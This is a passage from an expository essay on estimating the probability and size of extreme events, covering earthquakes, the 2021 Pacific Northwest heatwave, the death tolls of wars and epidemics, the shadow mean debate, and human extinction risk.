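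The size of a fault limits the size of the earthquakes it can produce, which gives a bound that does not depend on the catalogue. But Holschneider and colleagues warn that the length of the largest possible rupture is generally unknown, and that estimates of how fast a fault moves often rely on the same earthquakes as the catalogue. Zöller and Holschneider (2016), in *The earthquake history in a fault zone tells us almost nothing*, conclude that indirect traces of past earthquakes also hardly constrain the maximum. Such traces can still improve estimates of frequency, as the Jogan sand does.

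### A heatwave above the fitted limit

Statisticians can also estimate an upper limit from the data without physics, because a negative shape parameter implies a finite maximum. In late June 2021, temperatures in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada exceeded many such limits and broke some records by as much as 5°C. The village of Lytton, in British Columbia, reached 49°C.

Bercos-Hickey, O'Brien and Wehner (2022), in *Anthropogenic Contributions to the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave*, fitted extreme value distributions to the hottest summer days at each American weather station from 1950 to 2020, allowing for the warming effect of greenhouse gases. Most of the 2021 highs were above the estimated upper limits, so the models gave them zero probability, even though the models had fit the earlier summers with no obvious problem.

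These limits are very sensitive to the shape parameter. Suppose the hottest day of a summer is usually around 35°C and the scale parameter is 2°C. The limit is then 43°C if the shape is −0.25 and about 48°C if it is −0.15. Seventy-one summers of data from one station aren't enough to distinguish these two shapes reliably, so an estimated limit should not be treated like a physical one.

Philip, Kew and colleagues (2021) found the same failure with temperatures averaged over the region. They then added 2021 to the data and obtained a return period of about 1,000 years. Bercos-Hickey and colleagues object that the distribution no longer fits many stations well once the data include 2021. *Preliminary analysis concludes Pacific Northwest heat wave was a 1,000-year event…hopefully* reports that if warming has set off some unknown process that amplifies heat, such an event might now have a return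 period of only 50 years.

Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, pooled data from 438 stations because neighbouring places share a climate and are often hot at the same time. Their model also accounts for greenhouse gases, El Niño and drought. When fitted only to data up to 2020, it gives upper limits that exceed more than 96% of the 2021 highs. This is a large improvement, but they built the model after the heatwave to explain it. One input is a drought index for each summer, calculated partly from temperature, so an analyst in the spring of 2021 probably could not have obtained the same limits. Also, a limit above the observed temperature shows that the event was possible but does not give its probability.

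Evidence from outside the station records does not settle the question. Zhang and colleagues describe tree rings that show no summer as hot in the region in the past thousand years, and a large set of climate simulations in which departures as extreme as those of 2021 occur about once in 100,000 years. The tree rings come mostly from a cooler climate, and the simulations may lack part of the mechanism that produced the heat. Several causes coincided in 2021, including a stationary area of high pressure, dry soil, and moist air that had warmed over the Pacific. Forecasting centres predicted the heat several days ahead, once these conditions were developing. Their models could therefore simulate the event from the right starting point, but estimating its long-run frequency requires knowing how often those conditions coincide.

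### Comparing the sources

The three kinds of evidence improve different parts of an estimate. Suppose the insurer in the 99-loss example finds an archive covering the 900 losses before its record began, three of which exceeded 50 million. The insurer can then estimate the probability of such a loss by counting, with no assumption about the tail. The result is 3 in 999, or 0.3%, close to the true 0.28%. For this to work, the archive has to be complete for losses of that size, and the old losses have to be comparable with new ones. An archive can also make large losses look too frequent, because people tend to remember disasters and forget quiet periods.

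A ceiling lowers the hidden mean but does not change how often losses exceed the sample maximum. If a contract limits every loss to 100 million, the hidden mean falls from 0.65 to 0.45 million, while the tail mass is still 1%. A ceiling therefore matters most for the price of cover. It helps only if it is firm, and a limit set by a contract or by the value of the insured buildings is much firmer than one estimated from a catalogue or from past temperatures.

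Simulating the mechanism can estimate both how often large events happen and how large they are, and it can account for changes such as a warmer climate or a new dam. It also requires the most knowledge, because an error in the mechanism can affect every simulated event. The sources work best in combination. On the Ahr, old flood marks showed how much water could come and a hydraulic model showed which streets it would cover, both without a fitted tail.

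Some risks have none of this evidence. An insurer that starts to cover attacks on a new kind of software has no archive to search and no equations for how attackers behave. The total value of its policies limits the possible loss, but that limit is probably far above any plausible loss. The main alternative to extrapolation is then expert scenarios, like those that banks use, and there may be no past events to check them against.

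## Wars, pandemics and human extinction

World population limits how many people a war or an epidemic can kill, but that limit is far above any recorded death toll. The Second World War killed about 73 million people, roughly 3% of those alive, and the Black Death killed about 137.5 million, or 35%. Tails fitted to such records often have a tail exponent (alpha) below 1, which implies an infinite expected number of deaths. That is impossible in a finite population, so any estimate of the mean needs an assumption about death tolls between the largest on record and the entire world population.

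### The shadow mean

Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, remove the limit before fitting the tail and restore it afterwards. If *y* people die, *H* is the world population and *L* is the smallest toll considered, the transformed toll is

*z* = *L* − *H* × ln((*H* − *y*)/(*H* − *L*)).

When the toll is a small share of the population, *z* is almost equal to *y*. With 7.7 billion people, the Black Death's toll of 137.5 million becomes 138.7 million. A toll of half the population becomes 5.3 billion, 99% becomes about 35 billion, and the whole population becomes infinity. Since *z* has no upper limit, an analyst can fit a generalised Pareto distribution to its largest values.

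Reversing the transformation turns every possible *z* back into a toll below *H*, so the mean is finite. If the fit above the threshold *L* has tail index alpha and scale sigma, the mean toll above *L* is

*L* + (*H* − *L*) × *e*^*k* × *k*^alpha × Gamma(1 − alpha, *k*),

where *k* is alpha × sigma/*H*, and Gamma with two arguments is the integral of *t*^(−alpha) × *e*^(−*t*) from *k* to infinity. Taleb and Cirillo call this the shadow mean because it is not visible in the data. It includes the hidden mean, the part that comes from tolls above the sample maximum.

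Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, applied the method to 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They scaled every death toll to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion. For conflicts with more than 145,000 scaled deaths, they estimated a shape parameter of 1.59, or an alpha of 0.63.

| Threshold (scaled deaths) | Shadow mean (millions) | Sample mean (millions) | Ratio |
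|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 36.8 | 12.8 | 2.9 |
| 100,000 | 36.8 | 15.2 | 2.4 |
| 145,000 | 36.9 | 17.7 | 2.1 |
| 500,000 | 56.5 | 28.8 | 2.0 |

The ratio of almost three at the lowest threshold is doubtful. Conflicts with between 50,000 and 145,000 deaths add very little to the total, so including them should lower both means by about the same percentage. The sample mean falls by 28%, but the shadow mean hardly changes, so the fits at the two thresholds give inconsistent estimates for the larger wars. The formula also gives a shadow mean of about 31 million, not 36.9 million, for the published shape and scale at the 145,000 threshold. The lower figure would make the ratio there about 1.7.

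### How good is the record of wars?

Many of the death tolls are rough guesses. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 to 36 million deaths. They rest partly on a fall in the number of people counted for tax, which may have happened only because fewer officials were left to count them. Other entries, such as the Mongol conquests, are many separate wars that historians grouped under one name. Cirillo and Taleb considered splitting long conflicts into 25-year pieces but conceded that any such cut-off would be arbitrary.

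They tested the effect of these problems by drawing each toll at random between its lowest and highest estimates, and by resampling the conflicts. The shape parameter stayed above 1 in more than 99% of the resampled records, so the result does not depend on a few entries. Resampling can't correct errors that mostly run in one direction, such as exaggerated tolls in old chronicles or small wars missing from the early centuries.

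Scaling past death tolls to today's population is a separate choice with large effects. It raises the toll of the An Lushan rebellion from the 13 million usually given to about 390 million, and that of the Second World War from 73 million to about 230 million, which makes the rebellion the deadlier of the two. The scaling assumes that the same war would kill the same share of humanity today. Cirillo and Taleb themselves observe that a war in ancient Italy could not affect Australia, whereas a modern war could spread everywhere.

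Scaling the record also affects the debate over whether war has declined. In the unscaled record, wars with more than 5 million deaths are 93 years apart on average. If they occur at random, the chance of 60 years without one is 52%, so the decades since the last one are no evidence of a decline. In the scaled record, the average gap is 35 years and the chance falls to 18%. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the data don't establish a trend in either direction. That conclusion holds for both records, although the scaled record supports it less strongly.

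### Epidemics and the slope of their tail

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, used the same method on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. For the 25 largest, which each killed about 200,000 people or more, they estimated a shape of 1.62 and a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths, compared with a sample mean of 13.9 million.

The comparison seems to understate the difference because of an error. The formula gives a shadow mean of about 57 million with the estimated scale for tolls above the threshold, 1.17 million. The published figure of 20.1 million uses a scale already reduced to account for the 65% of epidemics below the threshold, so the figure is roughly an average over all 72 epidemics. If so, the shadow mean for large epidemics is about four times the sample mean, and the mean for all epidemics is about 20 million instead of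 the published 7 million.

The shape parameter is also uncertain. Its standard error is 0.52, so a value of 0.6 is within two standard errors of the estimate, and at that value the mean would be finite even without a population limit. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge this in a footnote but, because of other diagnostic plots, prefer to treat the mean as apparently infinite.

The physicist Álvaro Corral doubts that the record supports a power law. In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), he reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found large gaps in the list. Between 737 and 1485 it contains only the Black Death, while since 2000 it has about one new epidemic every two years. A single history of epidemics in Spain supplied ten more with over 10,000 deaths each. Cirillo and Taleb had checked for missing events by deleting up to seven at random, but this can't restore events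 that were never on the list.

Corral then fitted a lognormal distribution, whose tail eventually falls faster than any power law, and it described all 72 tolls well. A power law fitted only the tolls above about 33,000 deaths. Its alpha kept rising with the threshold, from 0.34 at 33,000 to 0.45 at 360,000 and above 1 at the highest thresholds, whereas the alpha of a true power law would show no such trend. For the 21 largest epidemics, a likelihood test favoured the simpler power law, but it usually did the same for the largest values in samples that Corral simulated from the lognormal.

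Corral's lognormal fit gives an expected final toll of 109 million for an epidemic that has already killed a million people, whereas such epidemics in the record killed 21 million on average. The fit also implies that about one in 570 such epidemics would kill more people than exist. It therefore needs an upper limit too, and the expected toll depends on how the analyst imposes one.

Scaling deaths by population raises the same question for epidemics as for wars. The plague of Athens killed about 88,000 people, or 13.4 million when scaled to the modern world population. Corral asks why the deaths should be scaled using the population of the world instead of that of Greece, and why they should grow in direct proportion to population. In simple models of contagion they grow more slowly. The choice of scaling changes the estimated alpha very little in this case, but it matters for any claim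 about how many people an ancient plague would kill now.

### What the transformation assumes near the limit

The log transformation leaves the recorded tolls almost unchanged, so they can't be used to test it. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, showed how much depends on the transformation by keeping an alpha of 0.62 above 200,000 deaths and changing the distribution only for tolls near the world population of 8 billion.

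| Assumption about the largest tolls | Mean toll above 200,000 (millions) |
|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb's transformation | 26.5 |
| Power law cut off at the world population | 18.3 |
| All excess probability placed on the death of everyone | 29.9 |
| Exponential decline on a scale of 4 billion deaths | 12.5 |
| Exponential decline on a scale of 80 million deaths | 2.7 |
| Average in the record | 14.0 |

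These means differ by a factor of 11, and some are below the sample mean. Most of these curves begin to separate at a billion deaths, and Corral estimates about a 1% chance that 72 epidemics would include one above that level.

Taleb and Cirillo recommend their transformation because it is smooth, and argue that an abrupt cut-off gives a higher mean. Corral found that a cut-off gives a lower one. The transformation moves all the probability that a power law would put above the world population to death tolls just below it, so the probability density rises without limit as the toll approaches the world population. In the first row of the table, only one epidemic in 700 kills more than 63% of humanity, but these epidemics account for about 38% of the mean. Epidemics with higher tolls than the Black Death account for about 86%, so the shadow mean is mostly a consequence of the assumed curve.

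The practical limit on an epidemic's death toll may be far below the world population, because an epidemic rarely reaches everyone. Corral proposes finite-size scaling, a method from statistical physics for events limited by the size of their surroundings. It would measure how the largest death tolls grow with the area and population that a disease can reach. The method requires data on where people died in each epidemic, which the historical record doesn't provide.

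The two sides partly agree about the use of averages. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, advises against basing decisions about pandemics on an expected toll or any other single estimate, and Corral considers it pointless to calculate the mean when the data can't constrain it. The shadow mean shows that an average of past tolls is a poor guide, but it is much weaker evidence for any particular estimate to use in its place.

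### From past attacks to extinction

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Millett and Snyder-Beattie extend the tail even further, to human extinction, with an estimate they call "naive power law extrapolation". They use an alpha of 0.5, taken from earlier research, for attacks with chemical or biological weapons. The share of attacks that kill more than 5 billion people is then 5 billion to the power −0.5, or about 1 in 70,000. They assume that there is one attack a year and that one in ten attacks of that size would eventually lead to extinction, which makes the yearly probability of extinction about 1 in 700,000.

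The calculation for biological warfare uses an alpha of 0.41 and one new war every two years. It assumes that biological weapons would cause a tenth of the wars with more than 5 billion deaths, and that a tenth of those would end in extinction. Two other methods in the same article give quite different results.

| Method | Yearly probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| Power law for biological attacks | 1 in 700,000 |
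| Power law for biological warfare | 1 in 2 million |
| Accidents and misuse in research on dangerous pathogens | 1 in 63 million to 1 in 1.3 million |
| Survey at a 2008 conference (2% by 2100 for engineered pandemics) | about 1 in 4,600 |

The first estimate is very sensitive to small changes in its inputs. An alpha of 0.6 instead of 0.5 makes it nine times lower. The formula also treats every attack as killing at least one person, but of the 42 bioterrorism incidents that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite from 1972 to 2014, only one caused any deaths. Counting only fatal attacks would divide the estimate by about 40. The assumption that a tenth of the worst attacks lead to extinction is not based on any data.

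Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer these figures as rough orders of magnitude. They consider the estimates based on past attacks conservative, because future biotechnology might let more people build advanced weapons. Others put the risk higher or lower. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics over the coming century. In *Exaggerating the Risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers estimates of 1% to 3.3% by 2100 too high, and points to the many biosecurity and public health experts who doubt that the near-term risk is large.

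### Do the largest events have causes of their own?

Using one power law for events that kill anywhere from one person to 5 billion means assuming that the same process produces the smallest and largest events. The physicist Didier Sornette argues that this assumption often fails. The largest events may be "dragon-kings", which have their own causes, in which case a tail fitted to ordinary events can't give their frequency. In *Characterization of the frequency of extreme events by the Generalized Pareto Distribution*, which he co-wrote, Sornette also asks whether such events might be more predictable than smaller ones. A separate mechanism could have its own warning signs.

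*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), also by Sornette and a colleague, applies the idea to epidemics. Its baseline is 168 outbreaks between 1960 and 2015 that each killed more than 300 people, for which alpha is about 1.05. If this tail continued up to the 1918 influenza, which killed perhaps 58.5 million people, only one outbreak in 360,000 would be that deadly, or about one every 120,000 years at the recent rate. The 1918 pandemic therefore looks like a different kind of event. But the outbreak data leave out pandemics or count their deaths in only one country, which is partly why pandemics look exceptional.

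Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, reached the opposite result with a list that includes pandemics. They analysed 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 and measured the intensity of each as yearly deaths as a share of world population. A single generalised Pareto distribution, with an alpha of 0.71, fitted intensities over almost four orders of magnitude. At the recent rate of outbreaks, an epidemic as intense as that of 1918 has an estimated return period of 400 years, with an interval of 332 to 489 years. That interval is too narrow because it allows for errors in the recorded tolls but not for uncertainty about the distribution's shape, which was fitted to only one history.

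Marani and colleagues chose intensity partly to avoid assumptions about tolls near the world population. Yet in a conference abstract, they extend the curve to a pandemic that kills most of humanity and estimate a return period of less than 12,000 years. A pandemic that killed even half the population in a year would be nearly 90 times as intense as the 1918 influenza, the most extreme event in the record. The curve's good fit up to the intensity of the 1918 influenza is evidence that one mechanism produces events in that range, but it is much weaker evidence that the same mechanism applies to more intense events.

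Theory gives some support to a common mechanism. Taleb points out that a toll can have a power-law tail even if the growth that produces it is thin-tailed. If the logarithm of the toll, measured from some minimum, is exponentially distributed, the toll follows a power law exactly. A thin-tailed spread in growth rates can therefore produce enormous differences in deaths.

Corral considers a model in which each infected person infects a random number of others. If the average is below one, outbreaks stay small and their sizes have an exponential tail. If it is above one, an outbreak either dies out early or grows until something outside the model stops it. The model gives a power law, with an alpha of 0.5, only when the average is exactly one. Corral suggests that public responses could hold large epidemics close to that point, since people take precautions when deaths rise and relax when deaths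 fall. But those responses would probably have failed in an epidemic that could kill billions, so the argument for the power law would no longer apply.

To cause extinction, a disease would also have to overcome obstacles that hardly affect the death tolls of ordinary pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie list remote populations, rare genetic resistance and medical countermeasures. They also describe cases in which most of a population died. The Western Abenaki of North America lost 98% of their people after contact with European diseases, probably because several diseases arrived together and the population had no immunity. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic alone could cause extinction, but think one could contribute alongside other disasters.

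The mechanism changes more clearly for weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie illustrate a toll above 1,000 with an attack by the Aum Shinrikyo cult in Japan. The cult used a nerve agent, which can't spread from person to person, and most of the casualties survived. A biological weapon would have to be contagious to kill 5 billion people. In a nuclear war, most deaths might come from famine, after smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight and crops failed. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one climate model in which a war between Russia and the United States kills more than 5 billion people this way, and another that predicts much less smoke. The tolls of earlier wars can't settle that disagreement, because it is about how cities burn and where the soot goes.

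A separate mechanism can make the largest events more or less likely than a tail fitted to past losses implies. Engineered contagion could cause deaths that no past attack could have caused, while the isolation of remote islands could keep a pandemic from causing extinction. Estimating these effects requires evidence about the mechanisms, as it does for kinds of attack that nobody has listed.

### When the model may be wrong

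Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a very small calculated probability depends heavily on the chance that the calculation is flawed. The full probability of a disaster is the sum of two parts:

When an estimate of the probability of a disaster rests on an argument that may be flawed, the overall probability is the chance that the argument is sound times the probability of disaster if it is sound, plus the chance that it is flawed times the probability of disaster if it is flawed.

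ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that risk analyses of a particle collider gave probabilities of catastrophe from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in 50 million. If the argument behind the lowest figure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error, and the probability of disaster given such an error is 1 in 10,000, the possibility of error adds 1 in 10 million to the probability of disaster. The total is then about six times the calculated figure, and lowering the calculated figure further would hardly change it.

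The same sum can also give a reassuring answer, because a flaw in an argument for safety is not evidence of danger. If the probability of disaster given a flaw were one in a billion, the second part would be one in a trillion, which is small enough to ignore. The sum therefore requires a separate estimate of the danger that doesn't depend on the argument. For colliders, physicists have such an estimate from cosmic rays, which have long produced collisions at much higher energies without destroying anything. A second argument helps only if it wouldn't share the flaw in the first, and the cosmic ray evidence doesn't rely on the theory used in the main calculation.

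The extrapolation for biological attacks has no such support. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident in its yearly figure of 1 in 700,000, and thinks the risk might be 1 in 10,000 if that figure is wrong. The combined yearly risk is about 1 in 90,000, and nearly 90% of it comes from the 1 in 10,000 figure rather than the power law. That figure is itself a guess, so the calculation mainly shows that it is the number most in need of better evidence.

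### Infinite expected losses

Uncertainty about the model also affects the expected cost of a disaster. Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved what he called the dismal theorem. In standard economic models, an extra dollar is worth more to a poorer person. If its value is inversely proportional to the square of consumption, it is worth 100 times as much to a society whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of its former level.

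Weitzman considers a society that must use a limited record to estimate how variable its future consumption will be. If the logarithm of consumption is normal with a known spread, the expected value of an extra future dollar is finite. Averaging over an unknown spread replaces the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which has power-law tails. Each further tenfold fall in consumption still multiplies the value of a dollar by 100, but the probability of such a fall eventually shrinks by much less than a factor of 100. The expected value is therefore infinite, however long the record is. The predictive distribution for the 99-loss example had an infinite expected loss for a similar reason.

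Taken literally, the theorem means that society should sacrifice almost anything today to have slightly more after a catastrophe. William Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, replied that it holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He also objected that the second condition would commit society to paying an unlimited amount to avoid even a minute chance of extinction, and nobody behaves that way.

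A floor under consumption makes the expected value finite, but the result depends on where the floor is set. Suppose consumption falls to 10%, 1% and 0.1% of its present level with probabilities of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. These cases contribute 0.1, 1 and 10 to the expected value of an extra dollar, or 11.1 in total. With a floor at 1%, the third case contributes only 0.1 and the total is 1.2. Weitzman accepted that some limit must exist, but thought the main lesson was how much the result depends on it. Corral's comparison of epidemic models has the same problem, because capping deaths at the world population makes every mean finite but doesn't determine its value. Nordhaus's objection removes the infinity, but an analyst still has to justify the floor.

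### What survival shows

The length of time humanity has survived limits how high its extinction rate could plausibly be, and this estimate doesn't require fitting a tail distribution. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assume a constant yearly extinction rate, mu, so the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−mu × *t*). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. A yearly extinction probability of 1 in 87,000 would give only a 10% chance of surviving that long, and 1 in 14,000 would give a one-in-a-million chance. Counting from the start of the genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago, the yearly probability that gives a 10% chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000.

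These limits cover all natural causes together, including unknown ones, provided the danger has not grown. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that modern civilisation may be fragile in ways that early humans were not. Natural diseases can also spread much faster now.

A deeper objection is that nobody could have observed human extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that survivors underestimate the frequency of disasters that tend to eliminate observers. Suppose a type of disaster has a 10% chance of occurring in some period and kills everyone nine times out of ten. Of all possible histories, 90% contain no disaster, 1% contain one with survivors and 9% contain one without survivors. Among the histories in which people remain, only 1.1% contain the disaster, so people who take that frequency as the disaster's probability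 underestimate it by a factor of about nine.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Teruji Thomas (2024) argues that this does not bias properly drawn conclusions, because survivors' knowledge that they survived is also evidence. The probability of 50 periods without the disaster is 0.5% if its chance in each period is 10%, and 61% if its chance is 1%, so such a history favours the lower risk by a factor of 117. Someone who takes survival for granted before asking how likely that history was gets a factor of only 1.7, because taking survival for granted loses almost all the evidence.

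Whether the step is legitimate depends on how people should reason about their own existence. Its defenders say that an observation nobody could have failed to make can't favor one hypothesis over another. But a prisoner who survives a firing squad of 50 marksmen has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss, even though he couldn't have noticed anything if he had died. Thomas's position fits this case better. In the previous example, someone who only counts disasters underestimates the risk, but also counting survival as evidence removes the underestimate.

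Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that the limit for natural extinction changes little even if one accepts the shadow argument. They assumed that early humans had to pass a further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own past. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the correction raises the one-in-a-million limit by a factor of at most 1.2, and the 10% limit by about 1.6. The correction is small because, with a high extinction rate, the few lineages that reached the step would mostly have reached it early, and so would find a history much shorter than 200,000 years.

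The correction becomes severe only if the step takes a fixed time close to 200,000 years, because every observer would then find a long history whatever the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible because biological and cultural change nearly always involves some chance.

None of this offers much reassurance about dangers that humans created. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945, and 81 years of survival rule out only yearly extinction probabilities above about 3.6%, at the 95% confidence level. The record for engineered pandemics is even shorter, and the danger may be changing too quickly for a constant rate to describe it.
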